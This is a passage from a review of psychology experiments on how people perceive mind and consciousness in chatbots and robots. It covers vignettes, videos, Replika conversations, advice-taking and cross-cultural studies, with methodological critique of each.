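The largest effects mainly show that people accepted what they read. On a scale from 0 to 100, perceived autonomy averaged 75 after the autonomous description and 12 after the other description. The effect of sentience on perceived mind, about 45 points, partly reflects the same acceptance, because one of the six questions asked about feelings and participants had just read that Corion had moods and emotions. Their attitudes to AI in general, which the text didn't mention, changed much less.

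The effects on the property the text left out are more informative. Participants who read only that Corion was autonomous also rated it about 30 points more sentient, and those who read only that it was sentient rated it about 37 points more autonomous. Some of this may come from the story, because a machine that turns itself on when the room cools seems to have noticed the breeze, and one of the sentience questions was about perceiving with the senses.

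In the third and fourth experiments, with 741 and 1,451 people, every participant learned about both properties, and most of this spillover disappeared. The autonomous description accounted for roughly 30% of the variation in ratings of perceived sentience in the first experiment, but about 2% once the text also stated whether Corion was sentient. People evidently fill the gaps in a description, so a vignette that doesn't mention feelings does not leave readers neutral about them. This matters for studies of real products because the short descriptions they use leave out nearly everything.

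Sentience had a stronger effect than autonomy on perceived mind in both of the larger experiments. It accounted for 61% and 49% of the variation that the other factors didn't explain, compared with 14% and 11% for autonomy. Pauketat and colleagues combined 42 effects from all four experiments and found an average d of 0.90 for sentience and 0.70 for autonomy. These averages mix very large effects on Corion's described properties with small effects on attitudes. Sentience still ranked above autonomy when the researchers left out the ratings of autonomy and sentience.

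The smaller effects were less stable. Describing Corion as sentient raised support for bans in the second experiment, lowered it in the third and made no difference in the fourth. Pauketat and colleagues wondered whether the release of ChatGPT had changed people's attitudes between experiments, or whether the labels "autonomy" and "sentience" had confused participants. They removed the labels from the last experiment. Any one of these three results could have looked convincing if it had come from a single vignette study.

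### Watching a machine and hearing about one

A video can show a machine at work, which brings participants closer to the real system than a written description does. *AI and Consciousness* reports that a majority of participants in Scott and colleagues' video study attributed at least some consciousness to GPT-3, Alexa and a robot vacuum cleaner. A vacuum cleaner can't hold a conversation, so fluent language isn't necessary for such a judgement. But "at least some" is a low threshold, and because the three machines differ in voice, movement and purpose, we can't tell from the videos which feature participants were responding to.

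Allison Chen and colleagues made three videos about large language models for *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, each under five minutes long. The videos had the same narrator, introduction, conclusion and explanation of how the models learn from data, and differed in only one part. In that part, the machine video explained how the models produce text, the tool video covered the tasks they are suited to, and the companion video presented them as possible social partners with intentions. Participants saw one video or none, then rated language models from 1 to 7 on 40 mental capacities.

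The 470 participants in November 2024 were US adults without specialist knowledge of AI. Those who had watched the companion video gave an average of 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. The machine and tool videos made no reliable difference to the ratings. Chen and colleagues divided the capacities into three groups using factor analysis:

| Capacities | Companion video | All other groups |
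|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, such as remembering | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional, such as having intentions | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological, such as feeling tired | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The group that watched no video comes closest here to a bare-name study. Its average rating was 2.44, against 2.51 for the three video groups together, a difference that chance could easily produce. Five minutes of video changed people's ratings little, unless the video was about companionship, but those who watched any video were more confident in their ratings, at 4.95 out of 7 compared with 4.47.

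Even the companion video had a modest effect, an increase of 0.36 points, or 6% of the length of the scale. The sentient description of Corion moved perceived mind by about 45% of its scale. The questions differed, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is unsurprising. People already have opinions about ChatGPT, but they have none about Corion and no reason to dispute what the researchers say about it. Stone varied how a news story described language models and found no effect.

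Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new people in August 2025, asking about ten of the capacities. The companion video again raised ratings, and the increase did not differ reliably from the first one. This suggests the effect did not depend on one moment in the public discussion of AI, at least over these nine months.

In the second experiment, participants also answered eight difficult factual questions with the help of replies from "Theta", a fictitious system. The researchers had prepared the replies using GPT-4o and earlier material. Half of the replies were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. One reply said that people could dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then mentioned a complete ban on diving there. Some participants rated language models before this task and others after it.

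Among people who had watched the companion video, those who had already used Theta's replies rated its cognitive capacities at 5.41, compared with 5.83 for those who had not. In the tool group, the ratings were 4.79 and 5.33. Ratings of emotional capacities did not differ reliably. Across all four groups, using the replies had no reliable effect on either kind of rating, so the lower cognitive ratings in these two groups are only suggestive.

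Participants chose the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, whichever video they had seen. When a reply contradicted itself, agreement fell to 62% on average and to 57% among those who had watched the machine video. Presenting the system as a machine may have made people slightly more alert to contradictions, even though it did not lower their ratings of its mind.

### Which words make a chatbot seem conscious?

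When people rate real chatbot text, researchers can connect the ratings to particular words. In *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI*, Kang, Yun and colleagues (2025) took 99 passages from 39 conversations with Claude 3 Opus, a model Anthropic released in 2024. They asked 123 South Korean adults to rate, from 1 to 5, how conscious the AI seemed in every passage. The participants all knew that an AI had written the text.

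Three of the researchers scored each passage on eight features: self-reflection, logical reasoning, empathy, the AI's own emotions, knowledge, fluency, unexpectedness and the expression of a personal viewpoint. They then fitted a separate equation to each participant's 99 ratings:

rating = a + b₁ × self-reflection + b₂ × reasoning + … + b₈ × viewpoint + error

A positive b means the participant saw more consciousness in passages with more of that feature, and a negative b means they saw less. With one equation per person, the researchers could see disagreements that an average would hide. Suppose one person rates a fluent passage 4 and a plain one 2, while another rates them 2 and 4. Both passages average 3, so fluency appears not to matter, even though it affects both people's ratings.

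For 82 of the 123 participants, the eight features predicted better than chance how conscious the chatbot seemed. Among those 82, self-reflection was a reliable predictor for 39 and emotion (the chatbot writing about its own feelings) for 35, and both mainly raised the ratings. Knowledge was a reliable predictor for 39 and mainly lowered them. Empathy (recognising someone else's feelings) made little difference. These were the most common patterns, but each applied to less than a third of the full sample.

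Kang and colleagues sorted the 82 people into seven groups whose members showed similar patterns. Fluent language lowered the ratings of one group and raised those of another. Other groups responded mostly to surprising replies, self-reflection or emotion. Kang and Kim wrote in their later paper that people differ in the direction of the effect as well as its size. Perhaps some readers take fluent language as a sign of thought and others as a sign of a machine, but Kang and colleagues didn't ask people for their reasons.

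With 82 people in seven groups, the exact number of groups is uncertain. The separate effects of the features are also hard to establish, because passages that contain one often contain another. Statisticians measure this overlap with the *variance inflation factor*,

VIF = 1 / (1 − R²)

where R² is the share of a feature's variation that the other features predict. Kang and colleagues accepted values up to 10, which would allow the other seven features to predict 90% of the eighth. At that level the uncertainty around its effect would be about three times as large as it would be with no overlap. The researchers also observed differences between passages and did not create them. Passages with a lot of self-reflection may have come from conversations about consciousness, and the topic could have influenced readers. A firmer test would take one reply, add or remove a sentence of self-reflection,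 and show each version to different people.

After reading all 99 passages, participants rated the likelihood of AI consciousness from 1 to 5, and 46% chose 4 or 5. The average was about 3.3, above the midpoint, whereas the median American in the 2024 advice experiment rated ChatGPT's consciousness at 6 out of 100. Reading so many passages in which a chatbot often discusses itself could well raise the rating. But the countries, samples, models and questions also differed, and the South Korean participants had not answered the question before reading the passages.

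A researcher who used language models instead of people to rate transcripts would miss most of the disagreement between human readers. Kang and Kim had nine models rate the same 99 passages, 30 times each. Of the 270 sets of ratings, 268 most resembled those of a single human group, the one that responded most strongly to self-reflection.

### Rating a chatbot before and after meeting it

The most direct way to test whether contact with a system changes how people rate its mind is to collect ratings before and after. Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2026) reported four experiments with ChatGPT, LLaMA and Claude in *Attributing Mind to Large Language Models*. Some participants read short examples of a chatbot's replies and others talked to one. Ratings of agency rose afterwards, and in some cases so did ratings of experience, according to QOSHE's *When Chatbots Can Start to Seem Like They Have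 Minds* (2026), a reposted column by one of the researchers.

Reading selected examples sometimes raised the ratings more than a live conversation did. The column suggests this is because many people who talked to the chatbot used it like a search engine and saw it answer plain factual questions, while the readers saw it being funny or inventive. This fits the results from South Korea, where displays of knowledge tended to make a chatbot seem less conscious. The effect of "exposure" therefore depends on what people happen to see.

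The column gives the direction of the changes but no sample sizes, effect sizes or model versions. The versions matter because the work spans several years. The same three researchers posted a preprint on brief exposure to ChatGPT in March 2023, four months after the product's release, so some of their evidence concerns a much weaker system than those available when the column appeared in January 2026.

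Nor does the column mention a control group that answered twice without any exposure. Such a group is important because people may answer differently the second time for unrelated reasons. They may have thought about the question in the meantime, or become used to the scale. Suppose agency ratings rise from 30 to 36 among people who read chatbot replies, and from 30 to 34 among people who spend the same few minutes reading about gardening. The effect of the replies is

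(36 − 30) − (34 − 30) = 2

Without the gardening group, a researcher would report an effect of 6, including any change caused by answering twice. This is less of a problem when comparing reading with chatting. If the researchers assigned people at random to read or chat, answering twice would affect both groups equally and could not by itself explain why one group changed more.

A related experiment gives some reason to think that exposure does more than make people give higher ratings the second time. In *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind* (2024), participants rated their own minds, and how far agency and experience are uniquely human, before and after seeing a language model's replies. Their ratings of their own minds rose, but their belief in human uniqueness fell. A general tendency to give higher ratings would have raised both. These questions were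 about people, so the result only indirectly supports a change in how participants saw the chatbot.

### Fifteen minutes with Replika

In a live chat, participants choose their own questions and the system replies to them personally. Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, recruited 46 people at places such as community fairs, shopping venues and a museum, and had each talk for 15 minutes to a Replika companion called Jackie. Before the chat, half read a "minded" description that gave Jackie thoughts, a warm personality and a deep mind. The other half read that Jackie computed its answers and simulated social functions without a mind or emotions.

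The descriptions of Jackie had less effect than the descriptions of Corion, perhaps because participants could now check them against Jackie itself. At the end of the session, 12 of the 23 people who had read the minded description chose an answer that called Jackie a warm, empathetic entity, compared with 6 of the 23 who had read the other description. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers also looked for signs of a perceived mind in participants' own accounts of Jackie and found almost no difference between the groups. The minded description did make Jackie seem more companionable on one of two measures, the one about feeling in tune and present with each other.

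Banks and Li also measured perceived agency and experience, from 1 to 7, before and after the chat:

| | Before: AI in general | After: Jackie |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | 4.24 | 3.92 |
| Experience | 2.31 | 2.29 |

The two columns contain ratings of different targets, AI in general and Jackie, so comparing them doesn't establish that talking to a companion slightly lowers perceived agency and leaves perceived experience unchanged. A participant might rate AI in general with the cleverest systems she knows in mind, then give a lower rating to Jackie, with whom she has talked about the weather and food. Her ratings would fall even if the conversation had not changed her views.

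The article's other figures go in the opposite direction. Banks and Li report that agency rose by an average of 0.22 points in the "mindless" group and 0.52 in the "minded" group, although the overall average fell. Their statistics imply that these changes come from 36 people, so missing answers may explain part of the conflict, but the figures remain hard to reconcile. Experience fell by 0.22 points in the mindless group and rose by 0.11 in the minded group. This gap is equivalent to a d of 0.43, which would matter if it were reliable. But with 36 people, the data are consistent with anything from a small effect in the opposite direction to a very large one.

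Participants disagreed more about Jackie than they had about AI in general. The standard deviation of agency ratings was 1.06 before the chat and 1.53 after it. This may be because their conversations differed. Some participants made small talk, while others asked Jackie whether it had a mind. To explain why a live chat changes people's ratings, researchers need to analyse what was said in it, much as Kang and colleagues analysed their passages.

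### Are participants changing their minds or guessing the right answer?

Exposure to chatbot text raised ratings in the experiments by Jacobs and colleagues, lowered some of them in Chen and colleagues' second experiment, and had no clear effect in Banks and Li's. The simplest explanation is that people respond to the replies they see, so inventive replies make a system look more capable and self-contradictory ones make it look less so. This would also explain why Theta's faults affected ratings of thinking but not of feeling, since a contradiction about scuba diving gives people little reason to change their view of a system's emotions.

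Both the rise and the fall in ratings could also come from a *demand effect*, in which participants guess what the researcher expects and adjust their answers to match, either to be helpful or to avoid looking foolish. People who rate a chatbot, read three impressive replies and then answer the same questions again can easily guess that their ratings should go up, while people who have just worked through a series of contradictory replies can guess that theirs should be low.

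They could also explain why selected examples sometimes had more effect than live conversation. The researcher chooses the examples, so participants may guess from them what the researcher finds impressive. In a live chat, participants choose the topic themselves and have less to base that guess on.

Some designs are more open to this objection than others. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, each person saw at most one video and rated the capacities only once, so nobody had an earlier answer to revise. The companion video mentioned five of the 40 capacities, and its effect remained when the researchers left those five out, so participants weren't merely repeating what they had heard. But participants who guessed that the researchers wanted language models to seem human could still have raised their ratings of capacities the video never mentioned.

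The machine video provides a better test. If participants had simply followed the message, those who heard that language models are machines should have given lower ratings than those who watched nothing. The video did not reliably lower ratings of cognitive capacities, even though they averaged about 4.5 out of 7 and had plenty of room to fall. This result could still fit the demand explanation if participants already believed the video's message and so had nothing to adjust. But it counts against the idea that participants agree with whatever they have just watched.

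Banks and Li's experiment supports the same conclusion, though more weakly. Describing a companion as having a "deep mind and emotion" is about as strong a hint as a researcher could give, yet many participants did not repeat it after 15 minutes with Jackie. In the Corion vignettes, by contrast, participants knew only what the researchers told them, so it was reasonable as well as obliging to agree with the text. Ratings of Corion show what people infer from a claim about a machine, but they are poor evidence of whether people would believe the same claim about a product they use.

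The companion video is the best evidence that a message can change the mind people see in real language models, though the change is small. There is weaker evidence that contact with a chatbot has an effect of its own. That evidence would be much stronger if some participants had rated the chatbot only after seeing its replies, and others had rated it twice without seeing any.

### From a first meeting to months of use

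All of these experiments tested brief encounters. People who use a companion app for months can shape its character, and it can recall what they told it weeks earlier. Banks and Li cite evidence that this kind of memory, along with emotional conversation and attempts to build a relationship, encourages people to see a mind in a companion. Jackie, a stranger to the participants, could offer little of this in 15 minutes. But the novelty of talking to a machine may also wear off with longer use, which would lower ratings.

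Without experiments, researchers compare frequent and infrequent chatbot users. Kang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.31 between how often participants used chatbots and how likely they thought AI consciousness was. They suggest that attributions may change as more people become familiar with the technology. But, as with the American surveys of ChatGPT, the correlation doesn't show that use causes the belief.

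Chen and colleagues' two experiments do not show ratings rising as the technology spreads. On the ten capacities in both, the average rating for cognitive capacities fell from 5.58 in November 2024 to 5.22 in August 2025, while the average for emotional capacities stayed close to 2.2. However, the participants were different, and the researchers had screened the first sample for knowledge of AI and the second for how often they used language models.

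Following the same users over time would help, but the results can be skewed if some people stop using the product. Suppose ten people start using a companion app, and five rate its capacity for feeling at 10 out of 100 and five at 40. The average is 25. If four of those who gave it 10 leave, the average among the remaining six is 35, although nobody has changed their rating. Researchers would have to keep surveying the people who left, or they could mistake sceptics leaving for users becoming more convinced that the companion has feelings.

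## Do the ratings show what people believe and how they behave?

Ratings are decent evidence of what people will say when a researcher asks, but weaker evidence of what they believe, and in some experiments they have predicted behaviour poorly or not at all. If a companion-app user rates her chatbot's capacity for feeling at 40 out of 100, for example, the number alone doesn't show whether she believes the chatbot feels anything, or how she treats it.

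### One answer, ten possible attitudes

Peters's 2026 taxonomy describes what could lead someone to answer "yes" to the question "Is ChatGPT conscious?" It starts by distinguishing between expressing a claim and thinking it. The "yes" is an expression, which researchers usually treat as a report of a thought. But people can say things they don't think, and some misread the question or tick boxes carelessly.

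Attributions can also be private or public. A person may call a chatbot conscious only in her diary or while talking to it, or she may say so on Reddit. An anonymous online survey falls between the two, because her friends won't see the answer but a stranger will. She might answer differently if an interviewer asked her in person.

A third distinction is between direct claims, such as "it is conscious", and indirect ones, such as "it cares", which normally imply consciousness without mentioning it. Surveys contain both kinds. Asking whether ChatGPT can feel guilt is indirect, since it is hard to see how something could feel guilt without feeling anything. Saying that it has memory hardly implies consciousness, because people also say that phones have memory.

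Peters then lists ten attitudes that could lead someone to say that a chatbot is conscious. The table applies them to the survey answer.

| Attitude | What the "yes" would mean |
|---|---|
| Strategic pretence | She gains something by saying it, for instance because she sells a companion app |
| Conformist affirmation | It seems to be the answer the researcher expects |
| Allegiance affirmation | It shows support for a group, such as a forum of Replika fans |
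| Imaginative affirmation | She is playing along, as people do with cartoon characters |
| Acceptance | She treats chatbots as conscious to be on the safe side, without judging that they are |
| In-between belief | She sincerely says so, but her automatic reactions don't fit |
| Unbiased belief | She believes it on the evidence she has, and would change her mind if the evidence changed |
| Biased belief | She believes it partly because it comforts her, and explains away objections |
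| Non-bizarre delusion | She is immovably convinced that her chatbot loves her, and her life suffers for it |
| Bizarre delusion | Her conviction belongs to a fantastical set of beliefs, such as that the chatbot is a god |

In the first three cases she is ready to say the sentence but needn't rely on it in her own thinking. Peters compares allegiance affirmation to the US conservatives who called Barack Obama the Antichrist. They presumably would have panicked if they had believed it, but they didn't. Acceptance goes further, because she uses the claim when deciding what to do, much as scientists use Newton's mechanics while knowing that it is an approximation. Full belief begins with the seventh attitude and may be reasonable, for example when a first-time user who knows little about AI concludes that a very humanlike chatbot is conscious.

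Peters didn't survey anyone, so we don't know how many real "yes" answers fall under each of the ten. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* attributes some of these answers to harmless fun or roleplay, but suggests that a significant number of users mean what they say.

The taxonomy also fits "yes" answers better than slider ratings, because someone who rates ChatGPT's consciousness at 2 out of 100 has claimed very little. A "no" can be just as ambiguous, since a respondent may deny that a chatbot is conscious for fear of looking gullible or because the idea unsettles her. *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* (2024) cites research in which denying that robots have minds helped people cope with finding them uncanny.

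### Looking for a perceived mind without asking about it

According to Peters, studies of consciousness attributions to AI have used only self-report. Most of the evidence from implicit measures therefore comes from studies of robots.

One measure is the *false-belief task*, which psychologists developed for children. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. A child who understands that Sally has beliefs of her own will say that Sally will look in the basket. Researchers can replace Sally with a robot. *Some Adults Fail the False-Belief Task When the Believer Is a Robot* (2020) found that some adults don't give the standard answer in that version. They may not think of the robot as having beliefs, or they may assume that its sensors kept track of the marble. Even the standard answer doesn't show that someone thinks the robot has beliefs, since they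 could expect it to go to the basket just because its stored data are out of date.

Researchers also ask people to predict or explain what a machine does, and check whether the answers refer to its goals. They can count the mental language in people's descriptions, or ask people to choose between a mental explanation and a mechanical one. *It feels, therefore it is* (Koban and Banks, 2024) cites several studies in which many people chose mental explanations for a robot's ambiguous actions. But people may use mental language because it is brief, as when they describe a software error by saying the program "thinks the file is missing".

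Social treatment includes politeness, protecting a machine and hesitating to switch it off. Keijsers, Bartneck and Eyssel (2021) point out in *Pay Them No Mind* that studies of it have produced inconsistent results. In one experiment, people took longer to switch off an expressive robot when it had been both intelligent and agreeable. In another, they took longer to switch off a protesting robot when it had not behaved socially beforehand.

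Even cruelty toward a robot is hard to interpret, because bullying makes most sense if the bully thinks the target can suffer or feel humiliated. A person who taunts a robot may therefore see more mind in it than one who ignores it. Keijsers and colleagues mention interviews with children who had abused a robot in a shopping mall. About half of the children thought it could perceive its surroundings.

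### Where the measures disagree

Banks and Li cite several robot studies in which people's reactions did not match what they said. One of the main experiments in this area, *Theory of Mind in Social Robots* (Banks, 2020), used five tests of how people read another agent's mental states, covering false beliefs, white lies, intentions, and emotions in the face and voice. Participants responded to three robots much as they did to a human, as long as the social cues were similar and easy to interpret. But their responses were not associated with whether they said the agent had a mind.

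The explicit measure may be partly to blame. It was a yes-or-no question, and Keijsers and colleagues suggest that including a human among the agents led participants to reserve "mind" for something equal to a person's. Measurement error could also hide a real link. In the standard formula,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

where reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that isn't error. If the true correlation is 0.40 and each measure has a reliability of 0.5, researchers will see a correlation of only about 0.20. A single yes-or-no question is a crude measure, and a test that nearly every adult passes does little to distinguish one participant from another.

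Koban and Banks reanalysed six studies in which 967 people met or watched Ray, a humanoid robot that a hidden person controlled. Participants rated 20 of Ray's capacities from 1 to 7, then said whether it had "a mind". In the largest study, with 410 people, the average rating for emotional capacities was 3.50, below the midpoint of 4, yet 56% said Ray had a mind. In another study, the average was 2.55 and 47% said yes. The share who said yes was between 38% and 56% in five of the studies. For the sixth, the published table and the statistical model contradict each other.

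The two kinds of answer were only moderately related. For each extra point on emotional capacities, the odds of a "yes" were 1.76 times as high, so someone with a 50% chance of saying yes would have a 64% chance if she rated Ray one point higher. Ratings of perceiving, communicating and acting were more weakly linked to a "yes" (1.40 times the odds per point), and ratings of moral and social capacities were not reliably linked to it.

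Banks and Li misleadingly describe the capacity ratings in this work as implicit. Participants answered questions about whether Ray could feel happy or tell right from wrong, and Koban and Banks call both measures self-reports. Their results show that two explicit questions about the same robot can give quite different impressions, but not that anyone's behaviour contradicted what they said.

Keijsers and colleagues did observe behaviour. They use "explicit" for what they told participants about a robot's mind and "implicit" for emotional cues from the robot itself, so the terms refer to what they varied, not to their measures. In the first experiment, 193 people read about someone mistreating a robot, which was introduced either as a machine programmed to seem social or as a robot with a personality that was proud of its demos and nervous before its first experiment. In the second, participants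 interacted with a physical robot after a similar introduction and then had a chance to humiliate it. Telling people that the robot had a mind changed how acceptable they found the abuse but did not make them less likely to mistreat the robot themselves.

Brain scans have also differed from questionnaires, in both directions. Keijsers and colleagues describe one study in which participants reported as much empathy for a mistreated robot as for a mistreated human, but a brain area associated with empathy responded more strongly to the human. In another, people played a game against a human and two kinds of robot. Activity in brain areas associated with reading other minds was very similar for all three opponents, but participants rated the human and the humanoid robot as more intelligent than the other robot. A brain area can be active for many reasons, so neither scan shows what participants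 believed. Still, the first result counts against the assumption that people always see more mind in machines than they admit.

### Hidden belief or social habit?

A person may apologise to a chatbot and then tell a researcher that it has no feelings. Banks and Li describe two possible explanations. The person may see a mind in the chatbot during the conversation and deny it when reflecting afterwards, or may be following a habit learned from dealing with people, without ever attributing a mind to the chatbot.

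The first reading assumes that people form a quick, automatic impression and then correct it by reflecting. Keijsers and colleagues cite supporting research in which people perceived more mind when a second task occupied their attention, as they would if correction takes effort. In *The Embodied Hijack*, Macrine (2026) argues from evolution that people react to fluent conversation as a sign of a living mind, even when they know it comes from software, because until recently only living beings could hold a fluent, responsive conversation. Her argument concerns deeper reactions, such as feeling reassured when a chatbot "listens" or chastened when it disagrees, rather than saying "please" and "thank you", which may be mere habit. The paper is theoretical and reports no new experiment.

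The second reading goes back to Clifford Nass and Youngme Moon, who argued in 2000 that people apply social rules to computers without thinking, while denying that computers have minds. On this view, a person can thank a cash machine without secretly believing it has a mind, so the behavior doesn't contradict the denial.

Banks and Li's own experiment is weak evidence that habit isn't the whole explanation. If it were, describing Jackie as having a mind should have made no difference, but the description raised one of their two measures of companionability. They suggest that both explanations may be right, each for a different side of companionship. But their measures were ratings, so participants may have been echoing the description.

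Macrine predicts that people's reactions will depend on how many humanlike signals a system gives, regardless of what they believe about it. Confirming this wouldn't show which of the two readings is right, because social cues trigger habits too.

Limiting people's time to reflect would be a better test. *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* suggests suppressing or encouraging reflection, and Koban and Banks recommend asking for a quick answer followed by a considered one. Quick ratings of a chatbot should be higher than considered ones if people see a mind and then correct themselves, and about the same if they are only following habits. Participants would also need to rate a toaster both quickly and after reflection, in case hurrying makes people careless with the scale.

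Researchers could also test whether the reaction affects what people expect and do next. Someone who thinks she has hurt a chatbot's feelings should expect it to be less friendly towards her, and might give up a little money to avoid insulting it again. Someone who apologises only out of habit is less likely to do either. Another test is to have an obviously mindless machine, such as a ticket machine, use the same polite phrases as the chatbot. If people were equally courteous to both, their courtesy would be weak evidence that they see a mind in either.

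### Who takes advice from ChatGPT?

In an advice experiment, Colombatto and colleagues compared people's ratings of a language model with their decisions. They recruited 500 Americans and excluded 90, mostly for failing checks of their attention to the advice. The remaining 410 each answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw "ChatGPT's choice" and could change their own.

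The advice really came from people who had taken the quiz earlier, which let the researchers control its quality. It was right 62% of the time, about as often as the participants, so following it didn't make them more accurate overall. The advice conflicted with participants' first answers on 39% of questions, and they switched their answers on 58% of those.

Ratings of ChatGPT's consciousness had a correlation of 0.25 with how much participants said they trusted its advice in general and −0.10 with how often they switched. A Bayesian analysis found no clear evidence for or against a link between consciousness ratings and switching, but it found strong evidence against a positive link. Switching was more closely related to how much participants said they trusted ChatGPT on this particular task, with a correlation of 0.58.

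Intelligence and experience had opposite relationships with advice-taking, which may explain why consciousness, a blend of the two, had so little. The researchers fitted an equation that included both ratings and their product:

switches (%) = constant + 0.31 × intelligence − 1.04 × experience + 0.01 × intelligence × experience

The coefficient for intelligence had a 95% confidence interval of 0.15 to 0.46, and the one for experience had an interval of −2.04 to −0.04. It would be easy to conclude that experience matters three times as much. But because the equation includes the product, −1.04 describes a person who rates ChatGPT's intelligence at zero, assuming the researchers entered the ratings without adjusting them. The scale starts at 1, so no such person exists. At the average intelligence rating of 59, the slope for experience is about

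−1.04 + 0.01 × 59 = −0.45

Someone who rated ChatGPT ten points higher for experience would then be expected to switch about 4.5 percentage points less often. This figure is rough because the last coefficient is rounded to 0.01, so the difference could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 7.5 points. By the same calculation, someone who rated ChatGPT ten points higher for intelligence would be expected to switch about four percentage points more often. The product term wasn't statistically significant.

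The researchers didn't assign anyone to see ChatGPT as intelligent or emotional, so other differences between participants may partly explain these results. A participant who knows little about world populations has good reason to take advice, and may also be more easily impressed by ChatGPT's answers. More frequent users of companion-style apps switched less, by about 2.3 percentage points for each step on the frequency scale, and also rated ChatGPT as more conscious. The negative link between experience ratings and switching may therefore partly reflect the kind of person who uses such apps.

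Cause and effect could also run the other way, with people coming to regard ChatGPT as intelligent because they have found its advice useful. The quiz itself probably didn't have this effect, since intelligence ratings averaged 60 among those who took it first and 58 among those who rated ChatGPT first. But months of earlier use might have. *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it* (2017) describes a similar process, in which the way people treat a robot changes how much feeling they see in it, which then affects their attitudes towards it.

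Rating ChatGPT highly for "knowing" and "reasoning" is close to saying that it will get quiz questions right. People might trust an encyclopedia for much the same reason without thinking it has a mind.

To show that mind perception causes trust, researchers would have to randomly vary how much mind people see in a system while keeping its advice the same. Chen and colleagues came close with their companion video, which raised ratings of mind without making people rely more on the system's answers. However, the video's effect on those ratings was small, and both experiments used factual questions. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that perceived emotion may matter more when people want advice about relationships or mental health.

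### What to collect besides ratings

To claim that people *believe* a chatbot is conscious, researchers need to know what else those people would conclude from it. They could ask participants whether deleting the chatbot would harm it, what evidence would change their minds, and whether they meant their answer literally. Participants could then say that they were playing along, or that they don't know whether chatbots are conscious and treat them as conscious only as a precaution. Asking again some weeks later, in different words, would show whether the answer was stable. Comparing anonymous answers with answers that others will see would show how much participants adjusted them for an audience.

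To make claims about behaviour, researchers need a record of what the people who gave the ratings did, preferably when they had to give up some time or money. Researchers also need to see how those people treat a machine that almost nobody thinks has a mind, to know how much of their behaviour is ordinary courtesy. To claim that perceiving a mind *changes* behaviour, they need random assignment. This applies to moral concern as well as trust, since Ladak and colleagues' link between perceived experience and moral concern is a correlation between two sets of ratings.

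## Who takes part, and do the results hold for other people?

Most of the people who have rated an AI's mind live in the United States or Britain and are paid to answer online surveys. Their answers are probably a fair guide to which mental capacities other Americans group together, but a poorer guide to how much mind people in general see in a chatbot, because ratings differ between countries and may depend on what kind of AI a person already uses.

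### What matching leaves out

Researchers can ask Prolific for a sample with the same mix of ages, sexes and ethnic groups as the national population. Ladak and colleagues did this, but point out that their participants may not have been typical of the country in other ways.

The most obvious gap between participants and other people is in their experience with AI. *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026) describes its 200 Prolific participants as laypeople because the study did not require expertise in AI. Half of them used a chatbot every day and another 29% used one a few times a week, but 72.5% had never used a robot. Among the roughly 2,000 participants in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), only 4.5% never used an AI assistant. A sample of laypeople can therefore still consist largely of regular AI users.

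A survey panel can match the census on age and still give the wrong average if it has too many regular chatbot users. Suppose that in every age group, regular users rate a chatbot's capacity for feeling at 20 out of 100 and everyone else rates it at 8. If 30% of the country are regular users, the national average is 11.6. If 70% of the panel are, the panel's average is 16.4. Researchers who know the national share of regular users can correct for this by giving each non-user's answer more weight.

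Panels may not always overstate how much mind people see in AI. In the AIMS survey of late 2024, Prolific respondents were more than twice as likely as the census-matched sample to have talked to a robot or AI, but they were less likely to say that sentient AIs exist.

Interest in AI is harder to correct for than use of AI, because no census records it. *Hybrid Panels* (2026) compares people who said they would probably join a survey panel combining humans and AI with people who said they probably wouldn't. The willing group had more positive attitudes to AI, averaging 3.63 against 3.13. It also had a higher share of men and leaned slightly further to the right. The two groups did not differ in education, so a researcher who had matched the sample on education would have missed the difference in attitudes. The question was about an unusual kind of panel, so the gap may be smaller for an ordinary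 survey about chatbots.

Sampling matters less for the structure of a perceived mind than for average ratings. Weisman and colleagues report that paid participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, another online platform, have produced factors very similar to those of US adults approached in person at places such as the Department of Motor Vehicles. The similarity is not very surprising, because factor analysis depends on correlations. If everyone on a panel rated every capacity ten points higher than other people do, this would distort the averages without changing the correlations.

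### Body, heart and mind in five countries

In a 2021 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, a team led by Kara Weisman tested whether people outside the United States group mental capacities the same way Americans do. The team questioned 711 adults and 693 children aged six to twelve in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu, a Pacific island country. They chose these places to cover a range of religious traditions and ideas about the mind.

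The researchers asked simple questions, such as whether beetles get hungry, remember things or feel love. According to UMass Amherst's *How Concepts of ‘Mental Life’ Vary Across a Range of Cultures*, the targets included a rock, a cell phone, a child and a ghost. The researchers approached adults in public places such as bus stations and asked for five minutes, as Sloat reports in *The psychological concept that may change how you process your emotions*. They found most of the children through elementary schools. This recruitment reaches people who would never join an online panel, but it misses those who don't pass through such places.

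In all five countries, adults and children separated bodily sensations such as hunger and pain from cognitive abilities such as memory and thought. How they grouped emotions and social abilities varied more. Adults in the United States, Thailand and China treated these as a third group, the "heart" of Weisman's earlier studies, but the researchers found no clear equivalent in Ghana or Vanuatu. In Ghana, answers about love and pride tended to go with answers about cognitive abilities. In Vanuatu, pride went with bodily sensations and happiness with cognitive abilities.

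The team links these patterns to local concerns such as, in Ghana, protecting one's private thoughts from malevolent people and, in Vanuatu, keeping social harmony. Children were most like the adults around them in how they separated body from mind, and least like them in how they classified emotions. This fits the idea that people learn how to classify emotions from their society, but five countries are too few to establish which features of a society matter.

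The result suggests a problem for AI studies that use the usual "experience" score, which averages questions about emotions with questions about pain or hunger. A Ghanaian participant who attributes thought to a chatbot might also be more likely to attribute pride to it, so part of the experience score would reflect perceived thinking. Comparing that score with an American one would then fail at the first step, configural invariance. Nobody has tested this prediction for a chatbot, and the five-country study came out before ChatGPT.

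### One chatbot in ten countries

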